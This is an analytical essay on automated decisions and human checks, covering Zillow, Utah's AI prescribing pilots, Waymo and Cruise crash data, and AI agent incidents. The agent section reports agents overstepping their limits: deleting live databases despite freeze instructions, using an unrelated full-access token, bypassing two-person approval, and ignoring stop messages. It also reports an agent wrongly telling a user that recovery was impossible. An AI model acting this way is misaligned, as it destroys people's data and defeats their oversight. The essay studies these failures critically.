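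Some evidence suggests that Zillow bought the wrong houses. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 houses Zillow had bought. The prices Zillow paid in Austin implied that the houses had gained 27% a year since they last sold, while the city's average over five years was 6%. Zillow was listing these houses for 7% less than it had paid. This fits adverse selection, although some of the previous owners may have improved their houses. But Zillow's higher offers and the slowing market better explain why it went from a profit to a loss within months. Adverse selection can't explain that change, because owners had known more about their houses than Zillow all along.

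### Should high automation mean more spending on checks?

Srivastava and Sah's formula multiplies its factors, so halving the failure rate saves as much as halving the propagation probability. They still argue that companies with highly automated systems should shift spending from models to controls.

They start from a sound rule. A company should divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on accuracy reduces its expected loss by as much as the last dollar spent on checks. For small improvements, the savings are:

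saving from accuracy = propagation probability × severity × fall in failure rate

saving from checks = failure rate × severity × fall in propagation probability

In Srivastava and Sah's equation, the propagation probability multiplies the saving from accuracy, because preventing a mistake is worth more when most mistakes go on to do harm. Checks become more valuable when the failure rate is high. The equation therefore doesn't support their inference that reducing the propagation probability brings a proportionally higher return when that probability is high.

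For the paper's example lender, which has a 3% failure rate and an 85% propagation probability, reducing the failure rate by one percentage point saves $425 per decision, while reducing the propagation probability by one point saves $15. This comparison understates the value of checks, because one point is a third of the failure rate but only 1/85 of the propagation probability. A 10% relative reduction in either saves $127.50 per decision.

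The answer therefore depends on what each reduction costs. Suppose that $100,000 would cut the failure rate by a fifth if the lender spent it on the model, or cut the propagation probability by half if it spent it on reviewers:

| Starting propagation probability | Loss per decision now | After spending on the model | After spending on reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $1,275 | $1,020 | $637.50 |
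| 15% | $225 | $180 | $112.50 |

In both rows, the money is better spent on reviewers. It would be better spent on the model in both if the same amount cut the failure rate by 50% and the propagation probability by only 20%. The level of automation affects the choice only if it changes how much each dollar reduces either one.

Spending on checks first is probably right for many companies. A company with no checks can probably add a simple limit, like the one that would have saved Knight Capital, at low cost, while a company that has already spent years on its model may find further gains expensive. But this argument depends on costs, and Srivastava and Sah give no evidence for their claim that companies currently spend too much on models and too little on oversight.

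### More accurate models and less attentive reviewers

The formula lets a company change one factor and hold the other still, which is often unrealistic. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake tend to pay less attention, as the research on automation bias suggests. The table shows what might happen to 10,000 decisions if a person reviewed every one:

| Error rate | Errors made | Share caught | Errors that get through | Reviews per error caught |
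|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 85% | 45 | 39 |
| 1.5% | 150 | 85% | 22.5 | 78 |
| 1.5% | 150 | 70% | 45 | 95 |
| 0.3% | 30 | 50% | 15 | 667 |

At an error rate of 0.3%, tired reviewers who catch only half the errors let 15 through, a third as many as the good reviewers in the first row. With no reviewers at all, 30 would get through, still fewer than in the first row. A large enough gain in accuracy can make up for any decline in the reviewers' performance.

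Less careful review can more easily cancel out a modest gain in accuracy. If the model makes half as many errors but reviewers catch 70% of them instead of 85%, the company has paid for a better model and is back to 45 harmful errors. If reviewers catch less than 70%, it has more harmful errors than before. Better accuracy can also make people more careful. With the sepsis alert, fewer false alarms would probably have led staff to take the remaining alerts more seriously.

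Reviewing also becomes poor value as a model improves. The company pays for 39 reviews to catch one error in the first row, and for 667 in the last. At some point it will want to stop reviewing everything, and it needs good evidence about the error rate to know when.

### Errors that the reviewers share

An 85% catch rate is also an average over different kinds of error, and a reviewer may catch nearly all of one kind and none of another. Suppose 100 of the 300 errors in the first row come from an assumption that the reviewers share with the model. They catch 85% of the other 200 and none of these:

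(200 × 0.15) + 100 = 130 errors get through

Hiring a second team with the same assumption wouldn't reduce the 100. Correcting the assumption in the model would remove them all.

Even if Zillow's vetting team had kept its full role, it would have had difficulty catching the pricing model's errors. Estate agents and pricing models both judge a house largely by what similar houses have recently sold for, and in the spring of 2021 recent sales pointed to a boom.

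Shared errors are also more expensive because they tend to happen all at once. Overvaluing a house with an odd layout lost Zillow money on that one house, but misjudging the whole market made it overpay for thousands of houses in the same quarter. A company that can't forecast any better needs a check that doesn't rely on the forecast, such as a cap on the number of houses, which it can enforce without knowing next year's prices.

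### Systems that do not work

In the examples so far, the model is usually right and the question is what to do about its mistakes. But in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that many deployed AI systems do not work, and that debates about AI ethics and policy too often assume they do. Some systems attempt an impossible task, such as detecting criminality from a person's face. Others are poorly designed, fail in conditions their developers didn't test, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. The paper recommends that regulators ask for evidence that a product works before they debate how to use it responsibly.

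If a system's output has no relation to the truth, adding a reviewer can't make the system work, because the reviewer would have to do the whole job and would probably do it better without seeing a wrong answer. The first Epic sepsis model was more accurate than that, but it fits the argument fairly well because hospitals adopted it before anyone independent had tested it.

The paper is weaker as evidence about how common such systems are, because it relies on reported failures and nobody reports the days when a system works. One of its failure categories, missing safety features, would include the Therac-25's lack of interlocks. Under the definitions used here, that is a fault in deployment design, so the paper's "does not work" covers more than wrong answers.

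AI has improved enormously since 2022, so the argument may be out of date for some tasks. The deployed system tested in the Swedish screening trial, for example, clearly worked. But progress hasn't been equally useful for every task. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that AI safety is not a model property, argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that predicting people's futures is much harder than generating text or recognising images, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet. House prices six months ahead are hard to predict for the same reason. Raji, Liu and others later argued that accurate predictions often fail to improve outcomes, which is compatible with the earlier argument because accuracy can be necessary without being sufficient.

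### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which software from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that some patients are already using it. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits how much harm a mistake can do. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

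This is a sensible way to combine checks with accuracy, because the early reviews protect patients and also measure how often the software is wrong. The difficulty is that 500 patients is a small number. If the software makes a mistake with probability p for each patient, the chance that it makes none in 500 is:

(1 − p)^500

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. So even if doctors find no mistakes at all, they can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, an error rate as high as 0.6%, or 60 patients in every 10,000. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of clean cases:

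| Patients reviewed without a mistake | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance after 100 patients. A flawless record at that point is still compatible with an error rate of 3%, the same as that of the lender's model, though the true rate could be much lower.

These limits also hold only if the doctors catch every mistake. If they catch half, a clean record over 500 patients is compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%. The first 500 patients also may not resemble later ones, especially if Nolla starts with simple cases or updates its software.

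Utah's other prescribing pilot sets more cautious review numbers but covers riskier drugs. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If all 1,250 reviews find no errors, the highest plausible error rate is 0.24%. A renewal is in some ways an easier decision because a doctor has already chosen the drug, but a wrong dose of a diabetes drug can put someone in hospital.

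The final stage of the acne pilot depends on how many prescriptions doctors sample. If they checked 50 a week and 0.6% of prescriptions were wrong, they would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one mistake in a given week, so it would typically take them about a month to notice one. The state's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for only twelve months and does not endorse the product, so Utah can reconsider once it has more data. A month's delay is probably tolerable for acne creams but would be much harder to defend for diabetes drugs.

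## Waymo and Cruise: cars with no driver to correct them

In Utah's acne pilot, doctors check fewer prescriptions as the software builds up a record. A driverless taxi has no driver to check its decisions, even on the first day. If its software steers the wrong way, the car has usually turned before remote staff could notice. On a simple reading of Srivastava and Sah's formula, these taxis should have a propagation probability close to one and cause a lot of harm.

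Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82% fewer. The count includes injuries to people outside the car and ignores who was at fault. Crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% lower. The table shows how many injury crashes Waymo would expect of human drivers over the same distance:

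| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. Chance has a larger effect on such a small count. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%.

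Waymo did this analysis itself, using a method its researchers had published in the journal article *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

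Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). It was unclear from the reports whether anyone was hurt in another seven crashes, but if all the unclear crashes for both Waymo and human drivers are counted as injury crashes, Waymo's rate is still about 75% lower.

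In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the car in front twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers, and other drivers ran into the back of them 13 times. Sudden braking can cause this second kind of crash. Waymo's rate for it was 40% below the rate for human drivers, but with so few crashes the difference could be due to chance.

### How much depends on the benchmark

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cautions that dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison valid, because the result still depends on the benchmark, the geography and the driving conditions. The two studies show how large this effect can be. Each estimated how many injury crashes human drivers have per million miles:

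| City | Waymo's estimate | Teoh and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises its human crash rate by 47% to compensate. This explains nearly all of the gap between Waymo's human rate and that of Teoh and colleagues in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate is still 3.6 times as high as theirs after the same correction, presumably mainly because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but its 90% reduction for San Francisco calls for caution. A deliberately harsh comparison of every injury crash Waymo reports there with the lower human figure gives a 47%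 reduction.

The independent study has its own weakness, because the researchers relied on crash descriptions written by the companies. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), Jang (2026) had a language model judge from similar descriptions whether crashes were serious enough to report. The forms for 512 crashes named a police agency, but the model judged 240 of those crashes too minor to report, nearly always because the description left out the facts that would have made the crash reportable. The researchers in the independent study may have missed some reportable crashes for the same reason. But they found 64, and Waymo would have needed about 203 to match the rate for human drivers.

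Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because about half of Waymo's cars in these crashes had nobody inside to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars cause injuries. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

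Both studies exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. Most other robotaxi companies don't disclose their mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so nobody can calculate their crash rates, and Waymo may be unusually safe. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average human driver far too low a bar, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. But the ordinary driver is the relevant comparison for the deployment thesis, because ordinary drivers are the ones the taxis replace.

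Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo had none over 50 million miles, but average human drivers would also have none over that distance about a third of the time. At the human rate, about six would be expected over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in two, the difference could still be due to chance. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

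### What remains when the driver is gone

A car without a driver still has checks, but several of them rely on the same software that may have made the mistake:

| Check | Does it depend on the car's own perception? |
|---|---|
| Limits on where and when the car drives | Mostly not, if the company sets them from maps and weather reports |
| Several kinds of sensor | Partly, because the software must still interpret what they record |
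| Software that brakes or steers to avoid a collision | Yes |
| Remote staff who advise the car | Largely, if the car decides when to ask and what to ask |
| Gradual release of new software and new areas | No, but someone has to notice the errors |
| Recalls and suspensions | No, but they come after the first failures |

In April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove on. Better detection would not have helped, because the software had already detected the hazard. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the company responded the same day by keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and, in May, was still working on a permanent repair. The restriction works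 even if the software makes the same mistake again, provided that Waymo predicts the flooding.

### Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival until one of its empty cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the event from two investigations that Cruise commissioned:

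1. A woman crossed the road against the signal. The Cruise car accelerated as she crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the next lane.
2. The software predicted paths for her and for a human-driven Nissan in that lane that could have met. It did not treat this as a possible collision.
3. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. Less than a second later, the Cruise software lost its steady track of her.
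4. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's path 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Braking at once would have avoided her completely, but the software did not order braking until 0.25 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.
5. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, to get the car out of traffic. It started moving a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.
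6. Her body made a wheel slip. The software registered the slip as a fault and stopped the car, still without identifying a person. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. Investigators also found that the car was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car's body blocked the lidar's view of her, and although a side camera showed her legs throughout, the software never classified them.

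Engineers call the pull-over a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the chance of another crash. Pulling over is often a good idea, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Cruise had also faced public criticism for cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suggests this may have influenced the design. He finds no sign of a broken part or a programming fault in the investigation. Like Leveson's chemical reactor, the system followed a rule that was dangerous in a situation its designers had not planned for.

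Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. If Cruise had required every car to stay still after a collision until a person had checked the scene, the woman would probably not have been dragged. The software's task would also have been much simpler, since it would have needed to detect only that the car had hit something, not what it had hit or where. The drawback is that cars would block some lanes after minor bumps.

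A correct output would also have prevented the dragging, and prompt braking would have prevented the second impact, though not the first. The pause could have prevented only the dragging. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car might have prevented both the second impact and the dragging by slowing down when the woman became stranded in traffic.

Cruise kept its fleet on the road after the crash, with the same software in its other cars. On 24 October California suspended its driverless permits. According to Cruise, this was partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. It recalled 950 vehicles in November. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24% of its staff.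 Koopman thinks the concealment did Cruise more damage than the crash, so the scale of its collapse is weak evidence of how dangerous its cars were.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past these buses after stopping for them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software had a rule against holding up "priority vehicles", which included school buses. The rule caused no known trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus and moved the car on.

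Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October after an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a bus. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but Waymo declined because it believed the software changes were enough.

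On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils. The software then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account and doesn't explain why the assistant answered incorrectly. It records that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

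The car had stopped, and a person's mistake set it moving again, which is the reverse of what human oversight is usually expected to do. Remote assistance was supposed to help when the software was uncertain, but the car treated one hurried or mistaken reply as permission to go. A rule that kept the car still until the bus drove off or a second person agreed would have been safer, though slower.

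In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, including one while a pupil was crossing the road, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation.

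In the 2025 cases, a correct prediction alone would have kept the cars stopped. Suspending service around schools at pick-up times would also have worked, without relying on the software to interpret a bus correctly. In January, either a correct answer to the software's query or software that could recognise the signals without a query would have been enough.

NHTSA is also investigating a crash on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries.

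### One mistake in thousands of cars

On 19 April 2026, five Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some changes and lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

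These cars share their software, so when one misreads a situation, the others are likely to misread it too. A bad update at Waymo has a wider effect than one human driver's bad habit because it changes the whole fleet. That fleet is growing. A Waymo recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles, and the later construction recall covered 3,871.

Corrections spread in the same way. Waymo restricted all its cars on the day of the flood, and it updated the whole fleet within 13 days to address the school bus problem and within 14 to address the construction zone problem. Nobody can retrain thousands of human drivers that fast. But an incomplete correction also reaches every car, as happened with the school buses. The update that caused the school bus problem had reached the fleet in the same way.

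Releasing software gradually should catch some bad updates, but it is poor at catching faults that rarely show up. In October 2025 Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that rate, they drove 16 million miles during the eight weeks of the school bus fault and received 12 citations, or one per 1.3 million miles. If a tenth of the fleet had tried the new software for a week, those cars would have driven 200,000 miles, with about a 14% chance of at least one citation. Waymo's own monitoring can find cases that bring no citation, so its real chances of catching the fault were better. Testing the software on a track with a parked school bus might have revealed the fault much sooner.

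The average crash rate is a poor measure of this kind of risk. Waymo's figures mostly pool all its software versions, so a worse release would, in its first few weeks, hardly change a record of 271 million miles.

### Does more automation mean more harm?

Waymo's record is strong evidence against the simple form of the claim. Removing the driver eliminated a check, but also the source of most ordinary driving errors. In the formula, a lower failure rate can outweigh a higher propagation probability. The crash figures measure only the combined result, so we can't tell from them how much each factor changed.

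With the same software, a car may still do more harm when nobody can intervene. The dragging in San Francisco supports this narrower claim, since a person in the car would very likely have stopped the pull-over. But Uber's car in Tempe had a person at the wheel who failed to intervene.

Accuracy alone may not explain Waymo's safety record, because the company also chose where its cars drove. Nearly half of its reportable crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, which suggests that it did much of its driving on slow streets. It kept off freeways during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, and the construction zone failures came after it had started using them. Keeping to slow streets is a deployment decision that makes both crashes and serious injuries less likely.

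The most direct test would compare the same software with and without a human supervisor in the car. Teoh and colleagues found that 25 of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes happened during supervised driving, but Waymo publishes its mileage only for driverless trips, so outsiders can't calculate the supervised crash rate. Even with that mileage, the two rates might not be comparable, because companies tend to use supervisors when they test new software or drive on new streets.

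## AI agents that act on live computer systems

An AI agent with access to a company's computers can run any command its permissions allow, including one that deletes the company's work, whereas Waymo's software can do little more than steer, brake and accelerate. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

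*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, reasons about it with some autonomy and acts towards a goal that a user has set. Many current agents combine a language model with ordinary code, called scaffolding. The model writes a command as text. The scaffolding passes the command to a tool, such as a database or a web browser, and returns the result to the model, which writes the next command.

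### From output to action

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. Suppose someone asks for help freeing up disk space, and the model writes a command to delete a folder of old photographs. The command is the output, the choice to run it is the decision, and the deletion is the action.

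When a chatbot suggests a command, the user decides whether to run it, because they have to copy it and run it themselves. Some agents ask for approval before each command. If an agent runs without approval, the scaffolding executes any valid command the model writes, and nobody separately decides whether to run it. The command then has the same effect as if the person whose permissions the agent is using had run it.

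The same wrong command is therefore a bad suggestion in a chat window and a lost folder in an agent.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service whose agent builds and runs software from instructions in plain language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an app with it. He had told the agent to change nothing and, according to SaaStr, repeated this eleven times in capital letters. The agent queried the database, got empty results and ran commands that deleted the live data, which included records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

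The agent could do this because Replit then used one database for previews, testing and the live app, as Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports. SaaStr says it had never imagined they would share one.

SaaStr also says that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin's warnings were part of the model's input, so they could work only if the model followed them. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, such instructions can lower the failure rate, but they don't change the propagation probability once the model has written a destructive command.

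When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back, Fortune (2025) reports. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reversed database changes. But according to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

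SaaStr describes the false answer as a lie, but it could equally have been a plausible guess by a model that lacked the documentation. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will produce an explanation when asked, and this model had just been wrong about something much easier to verify.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Within days he announced separate databases for development and live use, easier restoration, and a mode that let the agent plan but not make changes. In August, Palmer (2025), Replit's head of developer relations, announced that the agent could read the company's documentation.

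Replit now says that its agent cannot modify the live database and can access live data only through a read-only copy. This limit would have prevented the deletion whatever the model wrote. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any changes that might remove data and waits for the user's approval. A user who approves them without reading the warning could still lose data, much as Citigroup's trader went ahead with a trade despite 711 warnings.

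### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was a product of the company Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match.
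2. It looked for another credential and found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses at Railway, the company that hosted the database.
3. It used the token to tell Railway to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the mismatch. The volume held the live database.
4. Railway carried out the command at once. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

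The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane stresses that he used what he considered the best model available, so a vendor couldn't blame the deletion on a cheap model.

Crane says that Railway's tokens all had full powers and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Most of the narrower tokens he lists restrict which projects a program can reach, not what it can do there, so a token limited to the live project might still have been able to delete its database.

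Railway already had a suitable check on its website. When someone deleted a volume there, the deletion took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could undo it until then. Commands sent by programs, including the agent's, had no such delay. Railway has since added the same delay to them.

Crane also believed that he had lost his recent backups, because Railway stored them in the volume that the agent deleted. He restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, which also keeps off-site disaster backups, later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware confirms.

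| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Model's mistake | Ran destructive commands during a freeze | Deleted a volume without checking what it held |
| Permissions | Direct access to the live database | A token with access to the whole Railway account |
| Confirmation | None that the software enforced | None for commands from programs |
| Backup | Worked, though the agent said it would not | Seemed lost, until Railway recovered it |

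Neither company would have lost data if the model had followed its instructions, and it had all the information it needed to do so. A working check would also have saved the data. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data, and a 48-hour delay would have let Crane undo the deletion within minutes, though his customers might have had a short interruption.

In these cases, adding checks seems more useful than trying to make language models always obey warnings. Replit and Railway could each add a check within days, and it works for every customer and every model. Nobody could have guaranteed a model's obedience in that time.

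### Stops and backups that the agent cannot affect

A backup helps most when the agent has no access to it. On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber pages. He recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not access, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

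Like Lemkin's warnings, a message telling an agent to stop works only if the model acts on it, whereas ending the program does not depend on the model. Wang and colleagues describe an alignment director at Meta who watched an agent built on the software OpenClaw delete her emails. She sent it repeated messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then she had lost more than 200 emails.

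An approval rule can fail if the agent inherits the authority of the person it works for. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro received a bug to fix and an engineer's elevated access. According to Wang and colleagues, that access let it bypass the usual requirement for two people to approve a change. It deleted and rebuilt a computing environment, which took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

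### Research on agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give investigators a framework that sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors are the developer's choices, such as training data, standing instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as an ambiguous task, misleading information or more access than the task needs. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or carries out an action. The framework places these errors last in the causal chain, as results of the other two.

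In the PocketOS incident, the agent's wrong guess about the volume was a cognitive error, the powerful token was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding that let the agent send a destructive command without approval was a system factor. The framework helps list possible repairs but doesn't rank them. Ezell and colleagues note that testing such hypotheses requires activity logs and the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, which public incident databases usually lack. For Replit and PocketOS, the public mostly has the owners' accounts and the explanations the agents wrote afterwards.

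Wang and colleagues had to work from public records of this kind. They searched 3,754 records from two repositories, the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC, for agents by product name, tag and title. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between the agent and the people who used or encountered it, leaving 695 incidents. To estimate how many the search had missed, they checked 280 of the records it had not picked up and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230, so the 695 incidents are roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones.

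They sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, in three groups:

- While the agent works, it may exceed what the user asked for (261 incidents), or the user may be unable to tell where information came from (224), control the agent (81) or see what it is doing (38). Some users did not know they were dealing with an AI, or what role it had (88).
- Once something has gone wrong, people may not notice (152), may have no time to intervene (60), may try to stop the agent and fail (42), or may be unable to repair the damage (42).
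- Over months of use, the agent's behaviour may drift (56), its permissions may spread to new purposes (44), or people may come to depend on it too much (54).

An incident could count under several types. All 12 types occurred both when a user took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. But of the 60 incidents in which people had no time to intervene, 54 involved agents working largely alone, although incidents with such agents made up only 35% of the sample. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because the counts reflect what the press reported.

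The study concludes that the form a failure took depended less often on the model's competence than on how much the agent did between points of human involvement. This fits the Replit and PocketOS incidents, but the study was not designed to test it. It classified incidents by what people could see, stop or undo, and left out failures that did not arise between agents and people. It also did not compare the same model across different deployments, or different models in the same deployment. It uses "agent" broadly, to include companion chatbots and smart speakers.

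### Guardrails that predict consequences

Railway's 48-hour delay applies to every deletion, including the ones a customer wants. A more selective check would predict what each command will do and block only the harmful ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with four language models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Each model worked under three arrangements: with no predictions, with predictions it could request and ignore, and with a guardrail that checked proposed actions and returned for revision any that it predicted would be unsafe.

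The table shows results for digital office-style tasks, on scales from 0 to 100. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to its rules on tools, resources and information.

| Model | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional advice | Safety, blocking | Task completion, no predictions | Task completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
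| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

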